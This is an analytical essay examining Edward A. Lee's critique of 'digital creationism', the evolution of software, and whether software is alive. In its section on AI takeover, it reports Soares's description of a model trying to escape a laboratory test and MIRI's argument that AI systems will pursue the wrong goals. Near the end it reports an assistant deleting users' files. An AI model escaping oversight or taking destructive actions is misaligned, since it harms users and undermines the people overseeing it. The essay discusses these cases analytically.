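# Edward A. Lee's critique of "digital creationism"

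## What Lee means by digital creationism

Digital creationism is the belief that technology comes from deliberate, top-down design, so that every aspect of a program or device results from a decision someone made. The Berkeley computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee coined the term in his book *The Coevolution* (2020) to name a belief he rejects. He argues that people who write software mostly alter things that already exist, that most of their alterations fail, and that the ones that last are those that spread. He calls this process coevolution, the biologists' term for two populations each affecting which variants of the other survive. Lee's two populations are digital technology and the people who use it, together with their culture.

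Lee is an engineer who turned to philosophy late. According to a short biography, TU Wien's *Edward A. Lee*, he came to Berkeley after Yale, MIT and Bell Labs and has worked on software for forty years. He researches cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical things. He has written textbooks and two books for general readers, *Plato and the Nerd* (2017), about the partnership between people and technology, and *The Coevolution*.

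### Evolution, memes and the dispute with Dennett

Darwinian evolution is a change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates. In such a population, the traits of the members that reproduce most become common, and nobody has to foresee or want the result. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, an opinion article for Communications of the ACM, Lee (2018) insists on this sense of "evolution". Software engineers had long used the word for the gradual change of a single large program. Lee makes the more radical claim that whole populations of programs evolve along with the human cultures that use and develop them.

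For the cultural half of the story, Lee relies on the biologist Richard Dawkins, who coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for an idea or practice that spreads by being copied from person to person. A tune is a meme, and so is a habit of laying out code. Memes vary because people change them, deliberately or by mistake, and some get copied more than others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built on this in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where he explained the human mind, language and culture as products of Darwinian evolution. He contrasted them with software, his standard example of "top-down intelligent design", by which he meant making a thing by reasoning in advance about what it must do.

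Lee accepted most of Dennett's book but objected to the contrast. Dennett gave him someone to argue against and a phrase for the view he wanted to attack, but Lee did not get the idea of evolving software from their disagreement. In a 2020 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he traced it to George Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral*, in which Dyson visits a Google data center and comes to see its servers as a kind of living thing that looks after the people who look after it.

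One of Dennett's examples is the program that controls an elevator. An engineer works out every situation the elevator can meet and specifies what it should do in each, so all of the program's behavior comes from someone's reasoning. Lee grants this, but he replies that an elevator controller is a simple program and a poor guide to Wikipedia, a banking system or a smartphone. In a longer, undated reply on the website of his earlier book, Plato and the Nerd, he adds that it is hard to name anyone who designed a system of that size in anything like a top-down way. Programmers combined components that had been developed in the same way, and they revised the results for decades, with many failures.

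Dennett also cites the Internet as something "intelligently designed and built" for a practical purpose. It descends from the Arpanet, which the Pentagon's research agency ARPA funded to help military research. Lee calls this an oversimplification. ARPA paid for a few of the protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, and even those emerged from many failed experiments. The agency had little to do with web pages, search engines or YouTube.

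Lee is right about the history, but his reply does not fully answer Dennett. Although nobody planned the whole Internet, somebody may still have planned each part of it. The people who built the first search engines surely thought about what a search engine must do. Failed experiments are also weak evidence against Dennett, because an engineer who tries a protocol, sees it fail and works out why is still reasoning in advance about the next one.

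Lee's argument is stronger when he uses a passage that Dennett himself quotes. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain wrote of the fishing boats of Brittany that every boat is copied from another boat. A badly made one sinks before anyone copies it, so one could say that the sea fashions the boats. Boatbuilders had purposes too, and if Dennett credits the sea with their work, Lee sees no reason to treat software differently. He suggests that teenagers may have fashioned Snapchat. Dennett could answer that a boatbuilder can copy a good hull without knowing why it is good, whereas a programmer can usually explain what each part of a program is for. Lee would reasonably question how far that is true of programmers who paste in other people's code.

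### The definition and the bag of groceries

By 2020 Lee had his own name for the view, digital creationism. In *The Coevolution* (2020), a Rorotoko essay about his book, he defined it as the idea that technology is the outcome of top-down intelligent design, "where every aspect comes from a conscious, deliberate decision made by a human creator". *Are We Losing Control?* (Lee, 2021) gives nearly the same condition, that every aspect of a design results from an intentional human decision.

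The name "digital creationism" likens people who credit engineers for software to creationists, who explain living things by a creator's intentions. It is a good jibe but a little unfair, because software, unlike the eye, has known designers who can be asked what they intended and who often left notes about it. The question about software is therefore how much of the result is due to its designers.

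Lee writes in the 2021 essay that for most of his forty years as a programmer, he himself saw his programs as his own progeny, the pure result of his deliberate decisions. He now thinks this was like coming home from the supermarket and regarding the bag of groceries as a personal accomplishment. The groceries also depend on the car, centuries of agriculture and an economy that makes the food affordable. His programs likewise depend on the laptop, the programming language, the compiler that turns his text into machine instructions, and the answers he looks up on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. In the Rorotoko essay, he called his own few lines "a paltry permutation in a massive interconnected ecosystem".

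This is a persuasive argument about credit, but it proves less about design than Lee wants, because the shopper did choose what went into the bag. The shopper's contribution is small but still deliberate, and the roads and supply chain that dwarf it also involve many other people's decisions. A digital creationist could accept the whole story and conclude that software has thousands of designers rather than the one Lee once thought it had. To get from many designers to something like Darwinian evolution, Lee must also claim that their combined decisions produce something none of them aimed at.

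### A strong and a weak reading

Lee's definition depends on the words "every aspect". Taken literally, they make digital creationism the very strong belief that somebody intended each feature of a technology. The name also easily fits a weaker belief, that designers largely determine how a technology turns out, but with plenty of accidents and borrowed parts.

Hardly anyone can hold the strong version for long, because a bug is a feature of a program that nobody intended, and one bug is enough to refute it. Lee's best example of someone who held it is his younger self. Dennett comes near it when he writes that "all of this computer R&D" has been top-down intelligent design, but the fuller quotation in the post on Plato and the Nerd describes how engineers work. Dennett says they analyze the problem and weigh costs against benefits, and still end up on many of the same paths that blind evolution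 had found. A person can accept that account without believing that engineers intended everything they produced.

Anyone who hires an engineer to get one product rather than another relies on the weak version. On Lee's account, legislators also rely on it when they expect to protect privacy by changing what companies do.

The 2021 essay moves between the two. Lee defines digital creationism by the "every aspect" condition and says that things don't happen this way. He says engineers are more like agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. At the end he answers the question in his title by saying that we are not losing control, because "we never had control". The observation that some aspects of software are unintended would support only the first of these steps, since a person who doesn't decide everything can still decide most of what matters.

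Lee has a premise that, if true, would also count against the weak version, so he does not simply confuse the two beliefs. He claims that computers, tools, libraries and languages shape a program more than its author's deliberate decisions do, and that the surrounding culture determines its success at least as much as its design does. He supports this with a list of influences: editors that suggest code as one types, Stack Overflow, Google, and languages such as Rust and JavaScript. These influences matter, but he does not show that they matter more than the programmer's decisions. Programmers can use the same language and many of the same libraries to make a bank's website and a video game, and the most important difference between the two comes from what they set out to make.

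In the 2018 article, Lee agrees that software is written for a purpose but replies that earlier software, memes and the available tools shape the purpose itself. This is probably where he and a holder of the weak version actually disagree. Lee attributes a decision with a long history to that history. His opponent replies that every human decision has such a history, including a general's or a novelist's, and that people still find it useful to ask who decided. On that point the weak version seems to me better supported, at least until someone measures the proportions.

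Lee conceded in 2018 that top-down design "certainly" plays a role. He described much of modern software as a mixture of design and evolution, with safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls leaning toward design, and concluded that what we have overall is evolution helped along by elements of design. His textbook chapter *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) drops this mixture from its conclusion and states without qualification that technology is not the result of top-down intelligent design, although its abstract says only that an evolutionary process "plays a major role". The new conclusion agrees with the 2018 article if it means only that people did not intend everything. If it means that designers do not largely determine outcomes, it goes well beyond his 2018 position, and the chapter adds no measurement to support the change. He softened his position on control, however, now saying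 that we are "not really" in control.

### Whether people who fear AI takeover are digital creationists

The 2024 chapter adds a discussion of ChatGPT. Lee had yet to meet a scientist who was not surprised by the linguistic abilities of such systems, and he took that surprise as evidence against intelligent design. In a related remark in the Rorotoko essay, he says that people who fear losing control of AI "will not be reassured" to learn that they never had it. He told FUTURES Podcast that many doomsday books imagine a war with an alien species, whereas he would speak of an illness in a symbiotic relationship. A reader might infer that the fear of losing control depends on digital creationism, so that anyone who stops believing that engineers design these machines can stop worrying that the machines will escape their control.

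Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* recounts that in the second half of the twentieth century, people tended to picture AI as a system that someone designs by writing code. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) describes a different process for today's systems. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then run a fairly simple algorithm that adjusts the numbers over months as it processes trillions of words. The final numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can look at them and see what behavior they encode, the way an engineer can with ordinary code.

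The people most worried about AI emphasize this point. Kraus was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Its second chapter is titled *Grown, Not Crafted*. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares called this the "very most basic argument" for their conclusion. He said that when a model tries to escape a laboratory test, programmers cannot find the line of code responsible and switch it off, because "it's not the case that every piece was placed by a human". This is nearly the direct negation of Lee's definition.

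MIRI's *The Problem*, also from 2025, gives the same fact as a reason to expect that a superintelligent AI would pursue the wrong goals. It quotes an exchange from the television program *60 Minutes* in which the interviewer protests that people designed the system, the view Lee calls digital creationism. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, replies that people designed only the learning algorithm, which he compares to "designing the principle of evolution".

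Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is far more hopeful than MIRI but shares its starting premise. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's inner mechanisms emerge from these. Amodei attributes many of AI's risks to the resulting opacity. Lee had made the same distinction between what is designed and what emerges in his reply to Dennett on *Plato and the Nerd*, where he wrote that the structure of a deep learning program is designed "but its behavior evolves".

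Rejecting digital creationism does not answer the fear of AI takeover, because it grants the first premise of the argument behind that fear. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody designs what goes on inside AI systems, so nobody can be sure what the systems will pursue, and that this becomes deadly once they are capable enough. Lee can dispute the later steps, and his hope that people and machines will stay dependent on each other is an attempt to do so, but he cannot dispute the first without giving up his own thesis. He thinks complex software never comes about by design alone. MIRI values top-down design and thinks AI is dangerous because it lacks it. *MIRI's Approach*, an earlier statement of its research program, held that a highly reliable AI would need at least some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency".

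Kraus, a critic of the doom argument, objects to comparing AI training to natural selection because no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to see how things were going, tried clever test cases and made changes. AI companies can do all of that. This appeal to the designers is the weak version of digital creationism, or a modest relative of it, and Kraus uses it as a reason for calm.

The 2025 statements give less support to the other half of Lee's thesis, because "grown" does not mean "evolved". Kraus describes training as adjusting the numbers inside one model, and by Lee's own 2018 rule, Darwinian evolution happens to populations, not individuals. Hinton qualified his comparison with "a bit like". A model can have no parents, rivals or offspring and still have an inner structure that nobody designed. Whether software has anything that deserves to be called a parent, rival or offspring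 depends on how programmers copy, change and discard it.

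## Does software evolve by variation and selection?

Lee argues that software evolves in Darwin's sense. He told FUTURES Podcast that nobody writes a program from scratch. Programmers take code from the project-hosting site GitHub, Stack Overflow and the libraries that come with a language, then add a little of their own. Languages and tools also influence what programmers think of writing. Most programs die out, and the ones that spread best survive. Lee concludes that a program's surroundings explain more about it than its designer's decisions do.

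Lee coined the word "codeome", by analogy with "genome", for the stock of code chunks that programmers inherit and recombine. He calls a collection of programs a "technospecies" if they can "interbreed", meaning that programmers can combine their parts into new programs. *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* gives the example of JavaScript, the main language of web pages, whose programs typically consist of downloaded modules. The comparison with species is loose. Python programs routinely call libraries written in C, and a determined programmer can get almost any two programs to work together, so by Lee's test all software may belong to one technospecies. This barely weakens his argument, because bacteria also trade genes across species and still evolve.

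### Copying and descent

Lee's evidence for the copying is mostly his own experience. *DéjàVu*, a 2017 study by Cristina Lopes, Petr Máj and colleagues, counted duplicate files on a large scale. Máj (2023) reprinted it with the rest of his doctoral work in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*. The team downloaded 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding those the site labels as copies. The projects held 428 million files in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, of which only 85 million were distinct. The distinct share was 60% in Java and 6% in JavaScript. Because the most common file was the empty one, the team repeated the count without very small files, and the proportions hardly changed.

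The JavaScript figure is high in large part because developers often upload other people's packages along with their own code. When the team traced 80 of the most copied JavaScript files by hand, 78 came from such packages. A project that uploads a thousand files from a library adds a thousand copies to the count, even if it uses only one function, so the count overstates how much of a program's behavior is borrowed. The count also covers exact copies, which are inherited without variation.

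The finding that some libraries spread inside other libraries fits Lee's argument well. Cordova, a framework for phone apps, includes the source code of a networking library called OkHttp, so developers who copied Cordova also copied OkHttp, even if they had never heard of it. Biologists call the same effect hitchhiking when a gene becomes common because it sits close to a useful one.

AI models have clearer pedigrees than ordinary programs. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data. The new model starts with all of the old one's parameters, so the words "parent" and "offspring" are hardly metaphors. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, where developers can record which model they started from. Some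 lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. The family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 members over five generations, and some plainly reproduced more than others. IBM's original had eighteen children, and only two of them had children of their own.

### Languages and tools

The thesis also has evidence on whether tools steer programmers. Máj and his coauthors examined pairs of similar but not identical files and found that tools had written many of them. In a sample of twenty Python pairs, seventeen were start-up code that Django, a framework for building websites, generates for each new project. Tools had also generated fourteen of twenty JavaScript pairs. So tools do write parts of programs, but they tend to write the parts that differ least between projects.

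Máj prints a C++ program and a Haskell program that both find the prime numbers up to 100. The C++ program tries each number in turn and clears a flag when it finds a divisor. The Haskell program states in one line the condition a prime must meet. Both list the same primes, but a programmer has to think quite differently to write each one.

Larger effects are hard to estimate reliably. An earlier study had linked programming languages to bugs, using about 50 popular projects per language. Máj reran the analysis on a thousand random sets of similar size and found that the estimates depended heavily on which projects were included. Lee's broader claim about context would be even harder to test, and he doesn't propose a way to do it.

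Lee also points out that the tools have themselves survived selection, which a simple list of influences would miss. A successful program may end up in a library or an editor and shape programs whose authors never ran the original, so it can leave descendants after people stop using it. Lee infers that how well a technospecies' members procreate matters more than how long they last.

### Which programs spread

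In Alain's example of the Breton fishing boats, the sea determines which hulls people copy. Lee gives that role to users. In the Rorotoko essay he says that teenagers may have fashioned Facebook, as he had said of Snapchat, and argues that a new variant succeeds less by technical excellence than by its ability to "go viral". In slides for a 2022 summer school in Vienna, Lee added that technology also shapes its users. Unlike the boats, which leave the Atlantic unchanged, Facebook changes teenagers, and for Lee this makes the process coevolution.

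Facebook's engineers also differ from boatbuilders in that they can watch what users do and change the product the same week. Web companies routinely show two versions of a page to different users and keep the one that scores better, often without knowing why it did better. This is about as close to Alain's sea as software gets. But the company chooses what to score, and could choose something else. If it rewards time spent on the site, it will get a site that holds people's attention.

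Lee uses the browser wars of the 1990s as his example of predation. According to his post on Plato and the Nerd, the rise of the web surprised Microsoft, and around 1995 the company began building Internet Explorer into Windows for free to kill off competing browsers. Few kinds of browser survive today. The example supports Lee's claim that good engineering may not save a program, since the engineers at Netscape, the leading rival, could do little about what came with Windows. It is a poor example of a process that nobody controls, because Microsoft's executives intended the result and largely got it.

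Later events fit his account better. Netscape published its browser's code in 1998, and Firefox, which grew out of it, is still in use. Microsoft eventually rebuilt its newer browser, Edge, on the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, and in 2022 it retired Internet Explorer, which had beaten Netscape's browser.

### Directed variation

The main objection to calling this Darwinian is that the variation is directed. A bacterium's mutations arise regardless of what the bacterium needs, whereas a programmer changes a program because she expects the change to improve it. Directed variation can improve a population even if every member leaves the same number of copies.

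Lee's first reply is that biological variation is less random than people used to think. Microbes acquire genes from other microbes, a process called horizontal gene transfer, and his Vienna slides set "horizontal code transfer" beside it. He told FUTURES Podcast that a programmer who stitches existing code together resembles a virus that splices DNA from one bacterium into another. The comparison is fair as a description of how the material moves, but the virus carries whatever fragment it happened to pick up, which may be useless or harmful to the cell that receives it. Gene transfer lets variation come in larger pieces, but the variation still isn't directed toward the cell's needs. A programmer who needs to sort a list looks for code that sorts lists.

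In the same interview, Lee said that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics much too quickly for random mutation to explain it. As a general claim, this is wrong. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis becomes drug-resistant through mutations in its own chromosome, and this can happen within a single patient. Useful mutations are rare, but bacterial populations are large enough to make up for it. If one cell in a hundred million has a protective mutation, a population of ten billion contains about a hundred such cells before the first dose. Many other bacteria pick up resistance genes from their neighbors, and Lee is right that this speeds up the process a great deal. Even then, the drug only selects for the gene, by killing the cells that lack it.

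Lee's other reply, in the 2018 article, is that "facilitated evolution is still evolution". He cites Andrew Parker's theory of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. Parker proposed that the evolution of eyes made predation possible and so set off an arms race. Lee argues that predators speed up the evolution of other species by killing many of their members, and that programmers are facilitators too. But a predator affects only which animals survive to breed, while programmers both decide which programs to keep and write the new versions.

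Breeding is a closer parallel, and Lee uses it himself when he calls programming partly "husbandry" and mentions wheat, cows and dogs. A breeder chooses parents with an aim in mind but has to wait for a useful variant to appear, while a programmer can write one. In producing variants, a programmer is more like someone who edits genes.

The models on Hugging Face show how strong the direction can be. Laufer and colleagues treated each model's short text record on the site, which includes its license, languages and task, as the model's DNA. They scored the similarity of two records by the terms they shared, giving more weight to rare terms. Siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent. Random copying errors would usually produce the opposite result, since each sibling would have its own errors, so fine-tuned models tend to depart from their parents in the same direction.

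Some of this likeness may come from record-keeping, since a fine-tuned model's record includes a tag naming its parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks. The changes in licenses are harder to explain this way. Across 320,065 links between parent and child, the license changed in about 15% of cases, mostly from restrictive or commercial licenses to looser ones. The license for Gemma, Google's family of open models, required developers to pass its terms on, but those who changed the license most often chose Apache or MIT, which contain no such terms.

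Lee needs an outcome that nobody aimed at, and this is probably one. Each developer changed the license of one model, and together they loosened the licenses of a whole population. But they made these changes when they created the new models, so the drift does not depend on loosely licensed models leaving more offspring.

None of this rules out Darwinian evolution in software, because Darwinian evolution does not require variants to come from any particular source. Directed variation matters because selection may then explain little about how software changes.

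### Dividing a change between selection and design

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two contributions:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the numerical value of a trait in one member of a population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Each member leaves w copies, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when members with a high z leave more copies. Δz is the average trait of a member's copies minus the member's own trait, and E is the average over all members of the first generation. The first term is the change due to selection. The second is the change between original and copy, which for software includes whatever programmers do to the new version.

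Suppose there are 100 apps, each with a score for how well it holds people's attention. Fifty score 2 and leave one copy each, and fifty score 4 and leave three copies each. Engineers then improve every copy by 1 point. At the start, the average score is 3 and the average number of copies is 2. Score times copies is 2 for a weak app and 12 for a strong one, so the average is 7. Subtracting 3 × 2 gives a covariance of 1, and dividing that by 2 gives 0.5 for selection. Since Δz is 1 for every app, the second term is 2/2, or 1. The new generation has 50 apps scoring 3 and 150 scoring 5, an average of 4.5. Selection accounts for a third of the 1.5-point rise, and the engineers' improvements account for the rest.

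Lee could reply by asking why the engineers wanted to hold people's attention. Perhaps companies that ignored attention went bankrupt, and the surviving ones trained their engineers to pursue it. Earlier selection among companies would then have produced the aim, but anyone applying the equation to one generation of apps would attribute the aim's effect to design. A defender of design can make a similar argument about the first term. If the strong apps left three copies because managers studied them and ordered imitations, then much of the selection was deliberate.

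The equation holds for any population with originals and copies, including a breeder's herd, so the fact that software fits it proves nothing. It does show that Lee would have to measure a trait, trace descent and count copies to support his claim that context outweighs decisions. The Hugging Face data could supply all three. So far Laufer and colleagues have mainly measured how traits change between parent and child, which belongs in the equation's second term. They leave to later work the question of why some model families grow and others die out.

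### What the surprise at ChatGPT shows

Lee takes the surprise at ChatGPT as evidence against intelligent design. The surprise shows that the designers had limited foresight, but it is not evidence of Darwinian evolution, because designed things often surprise their designers. For example, Pfizer's chemists developed sildenafil for chest pain, but it became famous as Viagra, a treatment for erectile dysfunction.

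Training lacks a population, and it is also directed at every step. Developers choose an objective, at first usually predicting the next word in a text, and the training algorithm calculates which way to adjust each number in the model to do better at it.

Lee is more convincing when he points to the many variants that developers discarded. Laboratories train trial versions, drop most of them and build on the ones that score well. Successful methods spread between laboratories as memes, through published papers and people changing jobs. Nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

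Developers also copy methods that nobody can explain. In 2020 the Google engineer Noam Shazeer tested several small changes to the transformer and found that some improved it. He had no explanation for their success and credited it to "divine benevolence". Many later models adopted one of his variants, much as a boatbuilder might copy a good hull without knowing why it floats. This weakens the reply that programmers, unlike boatbuilders, can say what each part is for.

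### Aircraft, elevators and predictable machines

Lee concedes that design plays a larger part in the software that controls elevators and aircraft, but adds that "even these have evolved". His evidence is that programmers have moved from plans that fix every stage of development in advance to methods that let them revise as they go. That describes how engineers organize their work, and a team can revise an elevator controller twenty times and still decide everything the final version does.

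Aviation regulators more or less impose Lee's "every aspect" condition as an engineering rule. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, calls for developers to trace the code of critical systems back to written requirements and to account for any code that has none. Safety-critical software still has bugs, but its makers treat an unintended feature as a defect to find and remove.

Lee has spent much of his career making software more predictable. His group at Berkeley designed processors with repeatable timing, so that engineers can know in advance how long a piece of code will take to run. He also helped create Lingua Franca, a language for programs whose parts run at the same time but still respond to the same inputs in the same way. Such work makes sense only if designers can settle much of a system's behavior beforehand. They also learn from failure and discard designs that don't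 work, but when they can, they do this in simulators and on test benches, against requirements they have already written.

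## Is software alive, and does it depend on us?

Lee claims that software evolves, and he also calls a running software system, such as Wikipedia, a living digital being. He told FUTURES Podcast that the phrase was the working title of *The Coevolution* until his publisher objected that it sounded silly. The comparison gives him hope because he reasons that machines that depend on people are more likely to form a partnership with them than to replace them.

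### Wikipedia, trait by trait

Lee's main example is Wikipedia. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* he wrote that it reacts to stimuli, runs by itself for a while, needs nourishment, repairs itself and replicates. In 2020 he added growth, inheritance and stable internal conditions. The software does some of these things itself, and people do the others for it.

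Software responds to stimuli. Servers send back pages requested over the network millions of times an hour, with nobody watching. Automatic doors respond to stimuli too, so this trait does little to separate living things from ordinary machines.

Software grows mostly through people's work. Wikipedia started on one server in 2001 and, as Lee wrote for Rorotoko, came to run on hundreds. People bought and installed those servers and wrote most of the articles. A program called Lsjbot generated millions of short articles from databases, but it did so because its author, the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, decided to run it. Those articles are why the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest Wikipedias.

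Wikipedia's nourishment is electricity, which the Wikimedia Foundation pays for out of donations. A plant, by contrast, grows toward the light on its own. Fundraisers write the banners that ask readers for money, which are the site's closest equivalent to foraging.

Self-repair is a better case. Lee points to vandalism detection, and on English Wikipedia a program called ClueBot NG does reverse many malicious edits within seconds. Human editors catch the subtler ones, and technicians replace broken disks. In Plato and the Nerd's *top down intelligent design*, Lee adds that Wikipedia even dreams, meaning that it indexes its pages in the background to make searching easier.

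Lee cites the computer-controlled air conditioning in the data centers as an example of stable internal conditions. Any modern office building would also meet that criterion. In March 2010 the cooling failed at Wikimedia's European data center, and servers shut themselves down to avoid damage, but the site depended on people to restore service. Engineers tried to redirect the traffic to Florida, but the switch went wrong and the site was unreachable around the world until they fixed it.

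Reproduction and inheritance matter most for Darwinian evolution. Lee counts the world's many other wikis as Wikipedia's progeny. Many of them run MediaWiki, which volunteers wrote for Wikipedia, so they inherit its code. Others are more like cousins, since the first wiki dates from 1995, before Wikipedia. A company that installs MediaWiki for its staff manual copies the program but none of the encyclopedia. People also have to install the software, and Lee concedes that machines reproduce "mostly with our help, for now".

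Software could depend on people and still be alive. Commercial banana plants are alive, even though they have no seeds and spread only because growers plant their offshoots. Once planted, though, a banana plant builds itself out of water, air and soil. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini distinguishes on this basis between organisms, which harness energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, and present AI systems, which pursue only goals that someone else assigns.

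### Life as a process

Lee would answer that this puts too much weight on what machines are made of. He holds that "life is a process, not a thing". Wikipedia still runs although its original servers are gone, much as a person outlives most of the cells she was born with.

Lee developed the principle partly in disagreement with Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, from whom he first heard the idea of living technology. In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, Kelly (2007) proposed adding all of technology to the six kingdoms that some biologists use to classify living things. Lee objects that this includes inanimate things such as a cornet, which just lies in its case, whereas a running program consists entirely of activity.

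Lee also says that most software dies, whereas Kelly says that technologies almost never go extinct. Kelly cites five thousand American hobbyists who chip about a million stone arrowheads a year. But his test for survival is whether anyone still makes the technology, while Lee's is whether anyone still runs the program.

A candle flame is a process but is not alive, so being a process cannot be enough for life. A flame takes in fuel and oxygen, keeps its shape while its matter changes, and can light another candle. In his 2022 slides, Lee introduces a stricter idea, autopoiesis, from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts, as a cell makes its enzymes and membrane. Wikipedia, by contrast, makes none of its chips, and people wrote nearly all of its code.

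Lee's account of human life also creates a difficulty for him. To show that a person is more than the information in her DNA, he told FUTURES Podcast that he belongs to a chemical process that has run without a gap for four billion years, and that he would not be here if it had ever stopped. But a program can sit on a disk for thirty years and then run exactly as before. Dried seeds and frozen embryos come close to this, but nobody can restore a dead animal from a backup. New Books Network's *Edward Ashford Lee, "The Coevolution"* lists this difference among Lee's own counterarguments.

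Lee acknowledges other differences. People can copy software perfectly and send it at the speed of light. Software also has no body like ours. He thinks human thought depends heavily on having one, although he adds that self-driving cars are a step toward bodies for machines.

Lee says less about where one digital being ends and another begins. Wikipedia might count as a single organism, as several hundred language editions, or as thousands of processes on separate servers. A biologist can usually count individual rabbits, but anyone measuring selection among programs has to decide what counts as an individual, and that choice will change the result.

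### How literally Lee means it

Lee's statements on this vary widely. In 2018 he argued that a running program is more like a living thing than a meme is, so the idea of evolution applies more directly to programs. In 2020 he told FUTURES Podcast that living digital beings were "a metaphor", useful for seeing machines as something other than passive tools, and warned against pushing the analogy too far. For Rorotoko he put "living" in quotation marks and said that the word did not give machines rights or agency. He went further in his 2022 slides. On one he asks whether machines are developing autopoiesis as they increasingly design and maintain themselves, and on the last he states that they are developing both autopoiesis and "an autonomous agency".

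Reviewers disagree about whether Lee's living machines are a metaphor. One who read the full English edition took them as a metaphor, to be judged by whether it helps people understand their relationship with technology. Kubes (2024), in *Homo ex machina*, says the borrowings from biology are in no way metaphorical. She notes that Lee describes machines as aging, dying and being killed, and finds him completely serious about applying evolutionary principles to people and machines. But she reviewed a German edition that contains only the last two chapters. It leaves out chapter 2, where Lee makes the case for likening digital technology to living things, and chapter 7, where he argues that machines will never resemble us because they are made of the wrong stuff.

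The two readings are compatible if Lee means evolution literally and life metaphorically, which is how most of his statements up to 2020 read. Software does not have to be alive to evolve. Biologists have long disagreed about whether viruses are alive, but they still study how viruses evolve.

Much of what Lee wants to explain can be explained without calling software alive. He says that Twitter stirs up its users much as gut bacteria may make their host crave the foods the bacteria live on. (The claim about bacteria is a hypothesis with little direct evidence in people.) The users' reactions then shape the service, as they do at Facebook. An engineer can study this feedback loop without deciding whether Twitter is alive.

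### Kinds of symbiosis

Symbiosis is a close, lasting association between different species. It is mutualistic if both partners benefit, and parasitic if one benefits at the other's expense. It is obligate if neither can survive without the other, whether or not both benefit.

Lee compares machines to the bacteria in the human gut. In 2020 he thought a single human being was far more complex than all the computers on the planet, but people depend heavily on machines, as they do on gut bacteria. Taking too many antibiotics can make a person dangerously ill, and Lee expects that shutting down all computers would cause mass starvation. He wrote for Rorotoko that people and technology may be nearing obligate symbiosis.

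The mathematician David Mumford thinks humans and their machines have reached obligate symbiosis. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026) reads Lee as saying that people would be plunged back into the Dark Ages if their machines vanished, and calls this the definition of obligate symbiosis. His biological example is the cow, which cannot digest cellulose without the bacteria in its stomach. But people did live through the Dark Ages. Kubes says more carefully that the human species could still survive without its machines, even if a great many individuals would not. Today's software depends more heavily on us, because without people the power would fail and the software would stop running, probably within weeks.

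### Illness or invasion

Lee is optimistic mainly because machines need people to maintain and copy them. A program that badly harms people damages what it relies on, and people also fight back. He cites WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, encrypting files and demanding payment to release them. People responded by protecting their computers, which Lee compares to antibodies. Harmful variants therefore tend to disappear while useful ones spread, and the partnership grows stronger. This is why he describes failures as illnesses rather than invasions.

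WannaCry, which hit hospitals, is an awkward example of software as an illness. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it. The outbreak slowed when a security researcher registered a web address that turned out to stop the program. The attackers had also built it deliberately, using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and the American government blamed North Korea. Lee accepts that people can cause such harm on purpose, since he told FUTURES Podcast that people who deliberately build destructive technology frighten him more than machines do.

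He supports the argument with biology, saying that the coronavirus spread so well partly because it killed fewer of its hosts than some earlier viruses had. Biologists once widely believed that parasites grow milder over time for this reason. They now think it depends on how harm and spread are connected. In a simple model, the number of new infections caused by each infected host is

R = b/(a + c)

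where b is the rate at which the host infects others, a is the rate at which the infection kills hosts, and c is the rate at which infections end for other reasons. If b stayed the same, the mildest strain would always win. But a parasite that multiplies faster in the body often both spreads more and kills more. Let c be 0.1 per day. A mild strain with b = 0.3 and a = 0.05 has an R of 2. A nastier one with b = 0.9 and a = 0.2 has an R of 3, and a very deadly one with b = 1.0 and a = 0.4 falls back to 2. Selection favors the strain in the middle, which kills four times as fast as the mild one.

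Something like this happened in Australia, where the authorities released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Less lethal strains soon replaced it, but the most common of them still killed at least 70% of laboratory rabbits.

For software, *a* would be the rate at which people get rid of a program because of the harm it does. Lee says that Facebook beat thousands of similar programs because addictive products propagate best. If so, the harmful trait also makes the program spread, and Lee's own mechanism selects for it. People act quickly against a program that locks their files, but much more slowly when the harm comes with something they enjoy or falls on somebody else.

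Mumford gives the 2026 example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that needs access to all of a user's devices. It was mostly helpful, but it sometimes deleted important files or answered email in the wrong tone. Enthusiasts quarantined it on a second laptop and kept the old one for repairing its mistakes. Mumford expects OpenClaw to go extinct, though its users were still feeding it.

### What machines still need from people

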